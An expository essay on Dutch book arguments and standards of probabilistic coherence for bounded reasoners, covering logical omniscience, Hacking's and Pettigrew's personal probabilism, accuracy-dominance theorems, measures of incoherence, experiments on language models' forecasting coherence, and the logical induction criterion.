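# Exploitability by efficiently computable traders as a standard of coherence for bounded reasoners

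## Probabilities as betting prices, and the demand to know all of logic

Probabilities are coherent when they agree with at least one probability distribution over the possible outcomes. A forecaster who gives a probability of 0.60 to rain tomorrow and 0.60 to no rain is incoherent, whatever the weather turns out to be. The classic argument for coherence is that an incoherent forecaster who bets at her own odds can end up with a set of bets that loses money in every outcome. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher, mentioned the idea in passing in a 1926 essay, and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti developed it in the 1930s.

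The argument works well for weather and dice but badly for mathematics, because a fully coherent forecaster has to be certain of every theorem, including those that nobody has proved yet. No person or computer can manage that, so judging a reasoner with limited computing power requires a weaker standard. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposed that no betting strategy should be able to win without limit against the reasoner, excluding strategies that would take too long to compute. This standard and its rivals all start from the same betting argument.

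### Shares, prices and Dutch books

A share in a claim is a contract that pays $1 if the claim is true and nothing otherwise. Treating a probability as a price assumes that a reasoner who gives rain a probability of 0.60 will buy or sell a share in rain for 60 cents with anyone who wants to trade. She expects to break even on average either way. If she buys, for example, she expects to gain 40 cents with probability 0.60 and lose 60 cents with probability 0.40, so her expected gain is zero.

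Suppose she prices "no rain" at 0.60 too. A bettor sells her one share of each and collects $1.20. Exactly one of the two shares will pay, so tomorrow he pays her $1 and keeps 20 cents. Had she priced both at 0.40, he would have bought both for 80 cents and collected $1. A Dutch book is a set of bets like this, made at the reasoner's own prices and profitable for the bettor however the claims turn out. Each bet looks fair to her, but the combination guarantees her a loss.

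The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives a recipe of this sort for each of the basic laws of probability. If she prices a tautology at 0.95, the bettor buys it for 95 cents and is certain to collect a dollar. If she puts a negative price on anything, she pays him to take the share. The addition law needs three trades. Suppose she prices "the Reds win the league" at 0.30, "the Blues win the league" at 0.30, and "the Reds or the Blues win" at 0.50. The bettor sells her the two single shares for 60 cents and buys the combined one for 50. He gets back on the combined share whatever he owes her on a single one, so he keeps the 10-cent difference.

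An incoherent reasoner won't necessarily lose money. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, she can refuse to bet, or never meet a clever bettor, and a bettor who reversed every trade would give her a sure gain. So the threat of losing money can't be what is wrong with incoherence. Ramsey and de Finetti both took incoherence to be a kind of inconsistency. The rain example fits that reading quite well, because the two shares together are worth exactly $1, but the forecaster's prices for them add up to $1.20.

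De Finetti proved which prices avoid a Dutch book. For a finite set of claims, each possible outcome gives a row of numbers, with a 1 for every claim that is true in that outcome and a 0 for every claim that is false. "Rain" and "no rain" have two rows, (1, 0) and (0, 1). In the form that Pettigrew (2020) uses in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, the theorem is that a set of prices avoids a Dutch book if and only if it is a weighted average of the rows, with non-negative weights that sum to 1. Such weights are a probability distribution over the outcomes, so the prices that avoid a Dutch book are exactly the coherent ones.

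If the prices are a weighted average of the payoffs in the possible outcomes, the profit from any set of bets averages zero under the same weights, so it can't be positive in every outcome. If the prices are not such an average, they lie outside the shape that the averages fill (for rain, the line segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1)), and a flat surface separates the prices from that shape. The direction at right angles to that surface gives the number of shares to trade in each claim. For prices of (0.60, 0.60), the direction is (−1, −1), which means selling one share of each claim.

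Everything here turns on the list of possible outcomes, and the theorem does not supply the list.

### Certainty about the digits of π

The standard list contains exactly the outcomes that logic and mathematics allow. Garrabrant and colleagues use the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Mathematics allows only one answer, so the claim has a single row, which contains a 1 if the digit is a 7 and a 0 if it isn't. The only weighted average of a single number is the number itself, so a coherent price is exactly $1 or exactly $0. Garrabrant and colleagues reach the same conclusion from the law that an implied claim is at least as probable as the claim that implies it. If the digit is in fact a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, because a mathematical truth follows from anything. A perfect reasoner must then be at least as sure of the digit as she is that 1 + 1 = 2.

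The same goes for every provable statement, however long the proof. This demand that a reasoner be certain of every logical truth is called logical omniscience.

How much the demand covers depends on how the axioms are written. Some versions give probability 1 only to the tautologies of propositional logic (the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if"), others to all logical truths, and others to all necessary truths. The narrowest version doesn't require certainty about a digit of π. But even that version is too strict, as Pettigrew shows with a student who has just learned to draw up truth tables and whose teacher gives her the formula "if (if (if p then q) then p) then p". The formula is a tautology, and its table has four rows. She is surely not irrational to be unsure of it before she starts the table, or to grow surer with each row she fills in.

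In *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence*, the statistician I. J. Good (1950) considered the claim that the millionth figure of π is a 7. He called it natural, at any rate for betting purposes, to give this claim a probability of about one tenth, but conceded that he had to reject that judgment under his own theory, as under most others.

### The better-informed bookmaker

A bettor beats a price of 0.10 on the digit being a 7 by computing the digit. If it is a 7, he buys a share for 10 cents and collects $1. If it isn't, he sells a share and keeps the 10 cents. His Dutch book is a single bet, and he can't know which bet to make until he knows the digit. In the rain case, he knew nothing that the forecaster didn't, and she could have found the Dutch book herself by adding two numbers.

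That difference is the basis of an old objection. Beating someone by knowing more than she does shows that she is less well informed, not that she is irrational. A bettor with tomorrow's newspaper could beat any weather forecaster. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, credit the philosopher Ellery Eells with the point that de Finetti's bookmaker needs to know only one logical fact that the reasoner doesn't. To be safe from every such bookmaker, she would have to know every logical fact.

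The test can also favor the wrong answer. Suppose the reasoner must post a price on a claim that she knows is either a logical truth or a logical falsehood, without knowing which. Any price strictly between 0 and 1, such as Good's one tenth, exposes her to a sure loss. If she blindly picks 0 or 1, she may turn out to be right, and then no bet at that price can lose her money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that an intermediate price may still be more rational, because it reflects her evidence.

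One possible repair is to define "sure" more carefully. If a sure loss is one that the reasoner could foresee, the price of 0.10 is safe until she does the calculation. If it is one that some mechanical procedure could establish, the demand for omniscience about all logical truths also disappears, because no procedure decides for every sentence whether it is a logical truth. On this second reading, her price for the digit of π still exposes her to a sure loss, since many procedures compute digits of π and an ordinary computer can find the 87,653rd very quickly. That seems right, or at least defensible, because the objection excuses people from knowing what they had no practical way to find out, and it is much less convincing when somebody has a laptop and a free minute.

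### Loosening the demand: Good and Hacking

Good fixed this by changing one axiom. The original required any two logically equivalent claims to have the same probability. The replacement requires this only "if you have seen that" they are equivalent. All true mathematical claims are equivalent to each other, so the original axiom fixes the price of a bet on the digit in advance, while the new one leaves it open until someone computes the digit. Under the new axiom, a reasoner who finds a contradiction among her probabilities says that they are now unreasonable, rather than that they were unreasonable all along. Good thought this was useful well beyond philosophy, since chess players and applied mathematicians often save time by treating a claim as true because it is very likely.

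Before anyone has seen the relevant implication, Good's axiom alone permits a price of 0.90 for the digit as readily as 0.10. Garrabrant and colleagues make this complaint about the whole family of proposals that suspend a law of probability until the reasoner has proved the relevant implication. Such proposals leave most of the problem open because they don't specify what the probabilities should be in the meantime.

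Ian Hacking, a philosopher of science, changed the list of outcomes instead. In a 1967 paper, he argued that a Dutch book should count against someone only if it wins in every outcome she has not yet ruled out, whether by observation, reasoning or any other means. Pettigrew has since developed this into a full theory. De Finetti's theorem holds unchanged with the longer list of outcomes, and so does an argument that replaces money with accuracy. The resulting norm, which Pettigrew calls Personal Probabilism, requires a person's prices to be a weighted average of the rows for the outcomes she has not ruled out.

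His example has three sentences, A, B and C, where C is in fact "A or B". Their prices might be 0.50 for A, 0.40 for B and 0.30 for C.

| What the reasoner has worked out | Outcomes still open | What the norm requires of C | Is 0.30 allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about how the three are related | 8 | Any price from 0 to 1 | Yes |
| C is "A or B" | 4 | At least 0.50, at most 0.90 | No |
| C is "A or B", and A and B can't both be true | 3 | Exactly 0.90 | No |

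In the top row, no bettor can make a Dutch book against her, because as far as she knows, A could be true and C false. Once she sees what C means, a bettor can sell her A for 50 cents, buy C from her for 30, and make at least 20 cents in every outcome she still considers possible.

An obvious worry is that this norm rewards laziness, since someone who never reasons never rules anything out and so never breaks it. Pettigrew, following Hacking, replies with a theorem that Good published in 1967. If a person can get free information before making a decision, then by her present probabilities she can't expect to choose worse for having it, and she expects to choose better if it might change her choice. Reasoning isn't free, but the theorem still yields a rule that she should reason whenever the expected gain exceeds the cost. Suppose someone offers her a share in the digit claim for 10 cents,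 and her probability for the claim is one tenth. If she buys without computing the digit, her expected gain is zero. If she computes it first, there is one chance in ten that she buys and makes 90 cents, an expected gain of 9 cents, so she should do the calculation if it costs her less than that. Thinking costs an ideal agent nothing, so Pettigrew keeps logical omniscience as a requirement on ideal agents, though not on the rest of us.

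This is a good account of when to blame a person for not knowing some logic, but it has two weaknesses as a way to grade a set of prices. First, the judge needs to know which outcomes the reasoner has ruled out, and the prices alone don't reveal that. Second, the rule about when to think harder relies on the reasoner's own probabilities, including the bad ones. If she had arbitrarily priced the digit claim at 0.001 and could buy a share at that price, the expected gain from checking would be about a tenth of a cent, so she would have almost no reason to check.

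### Which bettors count?

Another approach is to keep the outcomes that mathematics allows and restrict the bettors instead. It includes the bettor who prices the rain forecaster's bundle at $1, but excludes any bettor who would need longer than the age of the universe to find his bets. A reasoner who could lose only to an excluded bettor is not at fault.

Computer scientists usually draw a line of this kind at polynomial time. A procedure runs in polynomial time if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, n. At n = 100, a procedure that needs n² steps takes 10,000 steps, which a machine that does a billion steps a second finishes in a hundred-thousandth of a second. A procedure that needs 2ⁿ steps, as a full truth table does for a formula with n letters, takes about 1.3 × 10³⁰ steps, which would take the same machine some 40 trillion years. Because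 the line is based on growth, it can mislead at any particular size. A procedure that needs n²⁰ steps also runs in polynomial time, but at n = 100 it takes 10⁴⁰ steps, more than the 2ⁿ procedure.

Standards of coherence for a bounded reasoner differ in which bettors they count. The first counts all of them, so every Dutch book is a fault, however hard it is to find, and a bounded reasoner can only try to keep the faults small. The second, the logical induction criterion of Garrabrant and colleagues, counts only traders that run in time polynomial in the number of the day, where a trader is a rule that specifies which shares to buy and sell for each day and price history. A third, more modest standard counts only bettors who work from a fixed list of consistency checks, for instance that the prices of a claim and its negation sum to $1. The fourth counts any bettor whose bets at one moment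 involve no more than a few logically related claims, in the hope that Dutch books this small are also feasible to find.

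## The view that every Dutch book counts

On the view that every Dutch book counts, coherence is the right standard for probabilities even though nobody fully meets it, just as accuracy is the right standard for measurements that are never perfect. A reasoner should therefore come as close to coherence as she can. Supporters of this view have to explain how incoherence harms someone who never bets, and how to tell a small fault from a large one.

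### A better score in every outcome

A forecaster whose probabilities allow a Dutch book loses accuracy. A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between a stated probability and the truth, where the truth is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. If the forecaster gives 0.60 to rain and 0.60 to no rain, and it rains, her two scores add up to (1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.6)² = 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52. The sum is the same if it stays dry. Without any information about the weather, she could have lowered it to 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 in either case by giving 0.50 to each.

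Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, proved that for every incoherent forecast on a finite list of events, some coherent forecast has a lower (better) total score in every possible outcome. Any change to a coherent forecast makes its score worse in at least one outcome.

For the Brier score, the proof is mostly geometric. The total score is the squared distance between the forecast and the row of 1s and 0s for the actual outcome. The coherent forecasts fill a shape whose corners are the rows for the possible outcomes. Let f be an incoherent forecast and g the nearest point to it in the shape. For any corner v, the angle at g between f and v is at least a right angle, because otherwise a small step from g toward v would come closer to f. By Pythagoras, the squared distance from v to f is then at least the squared distance from v to g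 plus the squared distance from g to f. Moving from f to g therefore improves the score by at least the squared distance between them, whatever the outcome. In the rain example, the improvement is at least 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02.

The improvement can be much larger than this minimum. In an example from Predd and colleagues, a forecaster gives probability 0.95 to one event and 0.55 to a second event that must happen if the first does. The nearest coherent forecast gives 0.75 to both, and its squared distance from the original is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08.

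| Outcome | Score at (0.95, 0.55) | Score at (0.75, 0.75) | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both events happen | 0.205 | 0.125 | 0.08 |
| Only the second happens | 1.105 | 0.625 | 0.48 |
| Neither happens | 1.205 | 1.125 | 0.08 |

The theorem covers many scoring rules besides Brier's, provided that they are "proper". Under a proper rule, a forecaster expects the best score when she states her actual probability. If her probability is 0.60, she expects a Brier score of 0.24 for saying so and 0.2425 for saying 0.65, where lower scores are better. If the rule used the plain difference instead of the squared one, she would expect 0.48 for saying 0.60 and 0.47 for saying 0.65, so that rule is improper. For the other proper rules, a different measure of distance replaces the squared distance, and the argument is much the same. The original proof assumed that the rule is continuous and that it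 adds up separate scores for each event. Later work dropped the second assumption, and Pruss (2021), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules*, replaced continuity with a weaker condition that he proved to be optimal.

De Finetti had argued from squared error as well as from betting. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane recount in *Proper Scoring Rules, Dominated Forecasts, and Coherence* that he showed both arguments lead to the same concept of coherence. The accuracy argument is the better defense of the standard. An incoherent reasoner can avoid a Dutch book by refusing to bet, but her forecasts are still less accurate than they had to be.

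The guarantee holds only for some coherent forecasts. A forecaster who moves from (0.60, 0.60) to (0.90, 0.10) becomes coherent, but if it stays dry, her score worsens from 0.52 to 1.62.

### Measuring the size of a fault

De Finetti only sorted prices into coherent and incoherent ones. Yet prices of 0.60 for rain and 0.41 for no rain seem a much smaller fault than 0.60 and 0.60. The sure loss alone can't measure the difference, because it doubles when a bettor doubles all his bets, even though the prices stay the same. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2002), in *Measures of incoherence*, therefore divided the sure loss by the size of the bets. When both prices are 0.60, a bettor who sells the agent one share of each claim makes 20 cents. Dividing by the total number of shares gives a rate of incoherence of 0.1, and dividing by the largest single bet gives 0.2.

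They also considered measuring a bet by the most that one party could lose on it, which has an odd effect on claims whose truth is already settled. Suppose a claim is certainly false and the reasoner buys a share in it at her own price. Her sure loss and her largest possible loss both equal the price, so the rate is 1 whether she paid 1 cent or 99. If the bet is measured by the number of shares instead, the rate equals the price, which makes more sense.

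Each way of limiting the bets corresponds to a way of measuring distance from coherence. De Bona and Staffel (2021), in *Updating Incoherent Credences*, discuss a measure that allows the bettor at most one share in each claim. His largest guaranteed profit then equals the total amount by which her prices would have to move to become coherent. In the rain example, both prices have to fall by 0.1, for a total of 0.2. Computer scientists had devised measures of inconsistency for databases of probabilistic statements independently of the philosophers' work on Dutch books. De Bona and Finger (2014), in *Notes on measuring inconsistency in probabilistic logic*, connected the two.

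The economists Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, limit the total instead. They call the result the arbitrage profit, the largest profit that a bettor can guarantee per unit of total stake. Let pᵢ be the price of claim i, and let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if claim i is true in outcome j and 0 if it is false. The bettor buys bᵢ shares in claim i, where a negative number means that he sells. Then

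arbitrage profit = max over b of min over j of Σᵢ bᵢ (Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ), with Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1.

The sum is his profit in outcome j. He picks the set of bets with the highest worst-case profit.

The arbitrage profit also measures how far the reasoner's prices are from the nearest coherent forecast, where the distance between the two is their largest gap on any claim. The proof that the profit can't exceed this distance is short. Suppose some coherent forecast q is within 0.05 of her price on every claim. The bettor's expected profit under q is Σᵢ bᵢ (qᵢ − pᵢ), which is at most 0.05 when his total stake is 1. A profit that he makes in every outcome can't exceed his expected profit, so it is also at most 0.05.

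The other half has to show that the bettor can make that much. The argument introduces an opponent who chooses probabilities for the outcomes to keep his average profit low. If she chooses after seeing his bets, she does best by putting all the probability on his worst outcome, so this game has the same value as the original problem. Because the average profit is linear in each player's choice, the minimax theorem from game theory applies, and the value stays the same if she chooses first. Her probabilities then amount to a coherent forecast, and the bettor does best by putting his whole stake on the claim where that forecast differs most from the stated price. His average profit is then exactly that gap, so she picks the coherent forecast whose largest gap is smallest.

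Andrews and Sarkar illustrate the measure with three answers that a language model gave about a stock's return on the next trading day. The unit is the standard deviation of the stock's daily returns over the previous 60 trading days, roughly a typical daily swing.

| Event | Stated price | Bettor's trade | Nearest coherent price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return from −1 to 0 | 0.4000 | Buys ⅓ of a share | 0.4111 |
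| Return from 0 to 1 | 0.3833 | Buys ⅓ of a share | 0.3944 |
| Return from −1 to 1 | 0.8167 | Sells ⅓ of a share | 0.8056 |

The first two events divide up the third, so their prices should add up to its price of 0.8167, but they add up to 0.7833. The bettor pays 0.2611 for the two purchases and receives 0.2722 for the sale. The payouts cancel, as they did with the Reds and the Blues, so he keeps 0.0111. The last column gives the same number as a distance, because each price has to move by 0.0111 to make the prices add up.

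Nascimento (2023), in *Bounded arbitrage and nearly rational behavior*, proved a similar equivalence in a more general setting, which includes pooling several people's probabilities into one. Behavior is close to some fully rational pattern if and only if the possible gains from arbitrage are small.

### Fifteen language models and the next day's return

Andrews and Sarkar applied the measure to 100 cases, drawing 50 trading dates from August to December 2025 and two stocks for each date. In each case, they gave a model the stock's previous 60 daily returns, without the company's name, and asked it to estimate the probability of some event on the next trading day. They divided the possible returns into four ranges, with boundaries at −1, 0 and 1 in the units above. These ranges combine into 14 events, excluding the impossible event and the certain one.

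The researchers asked the model each question in a separate session, so it could not see its other answers, much as a chatbot gets questions from different users. They then computed the best Dutch book against the 14 answers with a linear program, a standard type of optimization problem that computers solve quickly at this size. Across all versions of the experiment, they collected 365,100 forecasts from 15 models.

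The average arbitrage profit ranged from 0.0021 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. By the second meaning of the measure, even the coherent forecast closest to Mistral's answers differs from them by an average of about 20 percentage points on whichever of the 14 events has the largest gap. GPT-OSS-120B's answers still allowed a profit of at least 0.001 in 48 of the 100 cases and at least 0.01 in six. The models answered to four decimal places, so rounding could account for a profit of at most 0.00005. GPT-OSS-120B was more coherent by this measure than newer models on the list, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

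The models differed far less in accuracy than in arbitrage profit. Their average Brier scores ranged from 0.197 to 0.216, while arbitrage profit varied by a factor of about 100. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 differed clearly in arbitrage profit and 32 in Brier score. The two rankings were still similar, with a rank correlation of 0.91 (1 would mean identical rankings).

The dominance argument does not explain this correlation very well, because the improvements it guarantees are too small for the better models. The largest improvement in squared error that a correction can guarantee equals the squared distance to the nearest coherent forecast. At an arbitrage profit of 0.002, some coherent forecast lies within 0.002 of every price, so the guaranteed improvement is at most 0.002², or 0.000004, per question. That is negligible compared with a range of 0.019 in Brier scores. At a profit of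 0.2, the guaranteed improvement is between 0.003 and 0.04 per question, which is large enough to matter. Incoherence may therefore account for some of the inaccuracy of the worst models, but among the better ones the correlation more likely arises because abler models do well on both measures.

Adding questions that linked two stocks raised the average arbitrage profit by 0.0024. For each date, the researchers asked about the 14 events for each stock and about 16 joint events, such as both stocks falling below −1. An extra event can never lower the profit, because the bettor can ignore it, so some increase is unsurprising. To separate the effect of the number of events from that of the logical links between them, the researchers also compared sets of eight events. In the linked sets, four joint events split up a single range for one stock, so their prices had to add up to the price of that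 range. In the other sets, each joint event belonged to a different range. The average profit was about 0.001 higher in the linked sets than in the others, and this difference was about 0.002 in a version with two days instead of two stocks.

The wording of the prompt also affected the arbitrage profit available against GPT-OSS-120B. The researchers tried seven irrelevant notes from the person asking, and most of them raised the profit, some by a factor of about ten. The largest increases came from a remark that the asker knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of around 70%, and a remark that the asker felt really optimistic. "I had coffee this morning, by the way" also had a significant effect. Some relevant information raised the profit considerably too, including a news headline about the company and instructions to start from the share of past returns in each range. When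 the researchers simply supplied those shares, the profit fell.

Putting all 14 questions in a single prompt reduced the arbitrage profit against GPT-OSS-120B to about the level of rounding error. Averaging five answers to each question helped only a little, because 95% of the answers were identical all five times. So the model can evidently give 14 answers that are consistent with one another, but it doesn't when each question is asked separately.

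Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found a similar contrast with a yes-or-no test of whether a model's answers to related questions allowed a Dutch book. They started from questions about future events in politics, economics, technology and society. The test covered three rules: probabilities of exclusive and exhaustive events add up to 1, an event is at most as probable as one that it implies, and two descriptions of the same event get the same probability. They tested three models on ten scenarios for each rule. When each question had its own chat, more than half the scenarios had a Dutch book for almost every combination of model and rule. When the questions shared one conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. A yes-or-no test is easy to interpret, but it treats probabilities of 0.60 and 0.41 for an event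 and its complement as just as bad as 0.60 and 0.60.

Neither experiment involved difficult logic. Any of these models can easily add up a few prices, so limited computing time doesn't justify holding them to a weaker standard. However, the experiments covered only stock returns, and Andrews and Sarkar tested the effects of wording only on GPT-OSS-120B, so other models may respond differently to the same changes in wording.

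### Dutch books as a training penalty

The calculation doesn't use the actual outcomes, so it works on questions that nobody can score yet. Andrews and Sarkar asked about single trading days two, five and ten years ahead and found average profits between 0.007 and 0.008.

Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes using this property in training as well as testing. A developer would generate a set of events with known logical relations, ask the model for a probability for each, compute the profit of the best Dutch book, and penalize the model in proportion to that profit. The penalty changes smoothly with the model's answers and needs no human feedback. The developer could also describe each event in several ways and penalize any differences among the model's probabilities for the same event.

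Andrews favors this approach mainly because de Finetti's theorem works in both directions. A fixed list of checks, such as the ten in an earlier benchmark for AI forecasters, covers only selected rules of probability, whereas the linear program covers everything that coherence requires of the events in the set. If the profit is zero, no further test of the same answers can show them to be incoherent. He proposes similar tests for a model's choices among goods and its choices under uncertainty, where similar theorems exist.

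There is already some evidence that training helps. Andrews cites work in which reinforcement learning on forecast outcomes also reduced the arbitrage available against a model, though the training didn't target consistency. But he says the penalty can't be the only goal. A model certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent, as Andrews and Sarkar point out, so a developer still has to reward accuracy separately.

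### An ideal that nobody can reach

The obvious objection is that full coherence includes logical omniscience, so no bounded reasoner can achieve it. Supporters reply that she can approach it, and that she benefits from getting closer. The claim about benefit needs an argument, because it could have turned out that only complete coherence brings any benefit.

De Bona and Staffel (2017), in *Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters*, showed that for suitable pairs of measures, certain ways of becoming less incoherent always improve accuracy. In the rain example, the straight path toward (0.50, 0.50) is one of them. At the halfway point, (0.55, 0.55), the score is 0.505 whether or not it rains, so half the move brings three quarters of the improvement. Other ways of becoming less incoherent can reduce accuracy. Moving to (0.70, 0.40) halves the arbitrage profit, but if it stays dry, the score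 worsens from 0.52 to 0.85.

The size of a Dutch book may not be the right measure of the practical benefit. Konek (2022), in *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value*, argues that it is a poor measure of how well someone's probabilities guide their actions, and that proper scoring rules measure this better. His conclusion still gives some support to coherence as an ideal. If the scoring rules for accuracy and for practical value are similar enough, some small change toward coherence is certain to improve both.

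A graded measure can also guide a reasoner who stays incoherent. De Bona and Staffel describe two people, Jane and Clara, who both give 0.40 to "A and B", 0.40 to "B but not A", 0.90 to B and 0.10 to "not B". The first two probabilities should add up to the third, so a bettor can make a sure 10 cents. If they learn that B is true, Jane plans to give A a probability of 0.50 and Clara plans to give it 0.30. Jane's plan seems better, since both of them began by giving "A and B" the same probability as "B but not A". The standard rule for learning from evidence can't be used to compare the two plans, because it applies only to coherent starting points. De Bona and Staffel propose that a reasoner choose the plan that adds as little as possible to her sure loss.

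Another reply is that nobody has to check everything at once. For one stock and one day, the linear program has 14 claims and four outcomes. Andrews and Sarkar went up to four days, which gives 256 outcomes. This reply no longer works when there are many events, because 20 stocks on a single day already have 4²⁰ joint outcomes, about a trillion, and checking coherence is computationally hard in general. But for a modest set of events with known relations, full coherence is a practical standard, and there is little reason to use a weaker one.

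Logic and mathematics are a harder case. In *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019) make what they call a modest proposal to use rates of incoherence as a guide in these fields too. The reasoner would accept that her price for a bet on an uncomputed digit of π is incoherent, and the rate would measure how incoherent it is.

A claim about a digit of π has only one possible outcome, so the nearest coherent price is its truth value, 1 or 0. If a reasoner prices "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7" at 0.10, the arbitrage profit is 0.90 if the digit is a 7 and 0.10 if it isn't. This profit is the absolute difference between the price and the truth value, and using it as a penalty rewards dishonesty. Suppose an evaluator averages the penalty over many such digits, one in ten of which is a 7. Pricing every claim at 0.10 gives an average penalty of 0.18,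 while pricing every claim at zero gives only 0.10. A model trained on this penalty would learn to sound certain. Squaring the difference would fix this, because the average penalty would then be 0.09 for the honest price and 0.10 for zero.

But whichever distance is used, she has to compute the digit to find the nearest coherent price. The measure also does not reflect how much work that takes. The arbitrage profit is 0.90 whether she gives 0.10 to "17 × 3 = 51" or to a true conjecture that mathematicians have spent a century failing to prove.

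## The view that only efficiently computable traders count

A reasoner can satisfy the logical induction criterion even if she is open to Dutch books that would take too long to find. The criterion applies over an unlimited run of days instead of at a single moment. She fails it if some trader that computes its orders reasonably fast can keep winning from her forever while risking only a limited amount. She may lose to any trader for a while, as long as the losses eventually stop growing.

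### Prices, established statements and plausible outcomes

Each day, the reasoner posts a price between 0 and 1 for every sentence of a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic. Garrabrant and colleagues picture her filling in a spreadsheet with a row for each sentence and a column for each day. They call the sequence of columns a market and require only that some computer program can produce it.

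The spreadsheet tracks her beliefs by day, which separates what she already believes from what she could work out. Most people know at once that 1 + 1 is even, but they have to count the 1s in a long sum. She can therefore be unsure on day 3 whether the long sum is even and certain on day 4 without contradicting herself.

The deductive process, which runs alongside the prices, is a growing list of the statements established as true by each day. It could be a public database to which mathematicians submit machine-checked proofs. The standard example uses Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the whole numbers. By day n, the list contains every theorem that has a proof of at most n characters.

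The list determines which outcomes are still plausible. An outcome labels every sentence true or false. To be plausible on day n, it has to respect the meanings of "and", "or" and "not" and make every sentence on that day's list true. An outcome that labels "1 + 1 = 2" false therefore stays plausible until the deductive process produces that sentence, or others that force it to be true. The requirements are this weak because a computer can check them for any finite set of sentences, whereas a limited reasoner can't in general tell whether an outcome contradicts the axioms.

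Under Hacking's proposal, a judge had to know which outcomes the reasoner herself had ruled out. The deductive process is public, so the judge no longer needs to know this. The reasoner also can't avoid exploitation by refusing to think, because the deductive process keeps proving new sentences whether she thinks or not.

### A trader's plausible net worth

If a trader's rule tells it to buy bᵢ shares in sentence i at today's price pᵢ, the day's trades are worth

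Σᵢ bᵢ (vᵢ − pᵢ),

where vᵢ is the payoff of a share in the outcome under consideration. As in the formula for arbitrage profit, a negative bᵢ is a sale, but each bᵢ can now depend on the prices.

In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, a trader buys four shares in "1 + 1 = 2" at 90 cents each and sells three shares in "1 + 1 ≠ 2" at 5 cents each. It also sells one share in Goldbach's conjecture (the unproved claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) for 98 cents. It pays $3.60 and receives $1.13, a net cost of $2.47.

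| Outcome | Value of the shares | Net worth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 = 2, Goldbach's conjecture true | $3.00 | $0.53 |
| 1 + 1 = 2, Goldbach's conjecture false | $4.00 | $1.53 |
| 1 + 1 ≠ 2, Goldbach's conjecture true | −$4.00 | −$6.47 |
| 1 + 1 ≠ 2, Goldbach's conjecture false | −$3.00 | −$5.47 |

The trader's plausible net worth is the value of its holdings, including the cash it has paid or received, in any outcome not yet ruled out. At first it ranges from −$6.47 to $1.53. Once the deductive process establishes that 1 + 1 = 2, that rules out the bottom two rows and narrows the range to $0.53 to $1.53. The trader is now guaranteed a profit, although it has made no further trades and nobody knows whether Goldbach's conjecture is true.

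### What it takes to exploit a reasoner

A trader exploits the reasoner's prices if its plausible net worth never falls below some fixed limit but rises without limit. More formally, let W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) be the value in outcome W of all the trades up to day n, and form the set

{ W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) : n = 1, 2, 3, …, and W is plausible on day n }.

The trader exploits the prices if this set has a lower bound but no upper bound. The logical induction criterion requires that no efficiently computable trader exploit the prices. A logical inductor is any sequence of prices that meets this criterion.

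Suppose the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 0.50 every day and a trader buys one share a day. If the deductive process establishes the sentence on day 10, the trader's possible loss is greatest on day 9, when it has spent $4.50 on nine shares that might still be worthless. On day 10 it holds ten shares, which cost $5 and are worth $10 in every plausible outcome. Its net worth then rises by 50 cents a day. Because its net worth never falls below −$4.50 and has no upper limit, the trader exploits the reasoner.

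A trader can also profit from claims that nobody will ever settle. Suppose the axioms prove "A or B" but can neither prove nor refute either claim alone. The trader buys ten shares in A at 20 cents and ten in B at 30 cents, for $5 in total. Before the deductive process produces "A or B", both claims could be false and the trader could be down $5. Afterwards, at least one of them is true in every plausible outcome, so the shares are worth at least $10 and the trader is up at least $5. If she keeps offering those prices, the trader can repeat the purchase every day and exploit her. No share in A or B ever pays out, so these gains exist only on paper. That seems acceptable, because the two prices are inconsistent with each other, as the prices for rain and no rain were.

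A trader can exploit a reasoner without a sure profit, however, because the definition requires its net worth to rise without limit only in some plausible outcome. Suppose the axioms neither prove nor refute a claim, and the reasoner lets its price sink toward zero. A trader buys one share when the price falls to ½, another at ¼, another at ⅛, and so on. It spends at most $1 in total, which is the most it can lose, but accumulates an unlimited number of shares. Because the axioms can't refute the claim, an outcome in which it is true always remains plausible, and in that outcome the trader's wealth grows without limit.

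This trader has no Dutch book, since it might never win anything. A coherent reasoner could give the claim probability zero, because coherence allows zero for anything that isn't a logical truth. The criterion, usually described as a weaker version of coherence, requires the reasoner to know less on any given day, but in the long run it also forbids some prices that coherence permits.

### Why a trader's losses need a limit

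If the definition of exploitation did not limit a trader's losses, even sensible prices would count as exploitable. Suppose that every day the reasoner prices "this digit is a 7" at 0.10 for a new digit of π, too far out for anyone to predict. A trader could buy shares each time and increase its order after every loss, so that the next 7 wins back everything it has lost and a dollar more. As long as 7s keep turning up, this trader eventually comes out ahead, although her price is fair. But if the digits behave like random ones, there is no longest losing streak, so the trader's losses eventually exceed any fixed limit, and it therefore doesn't count as exploiting her.

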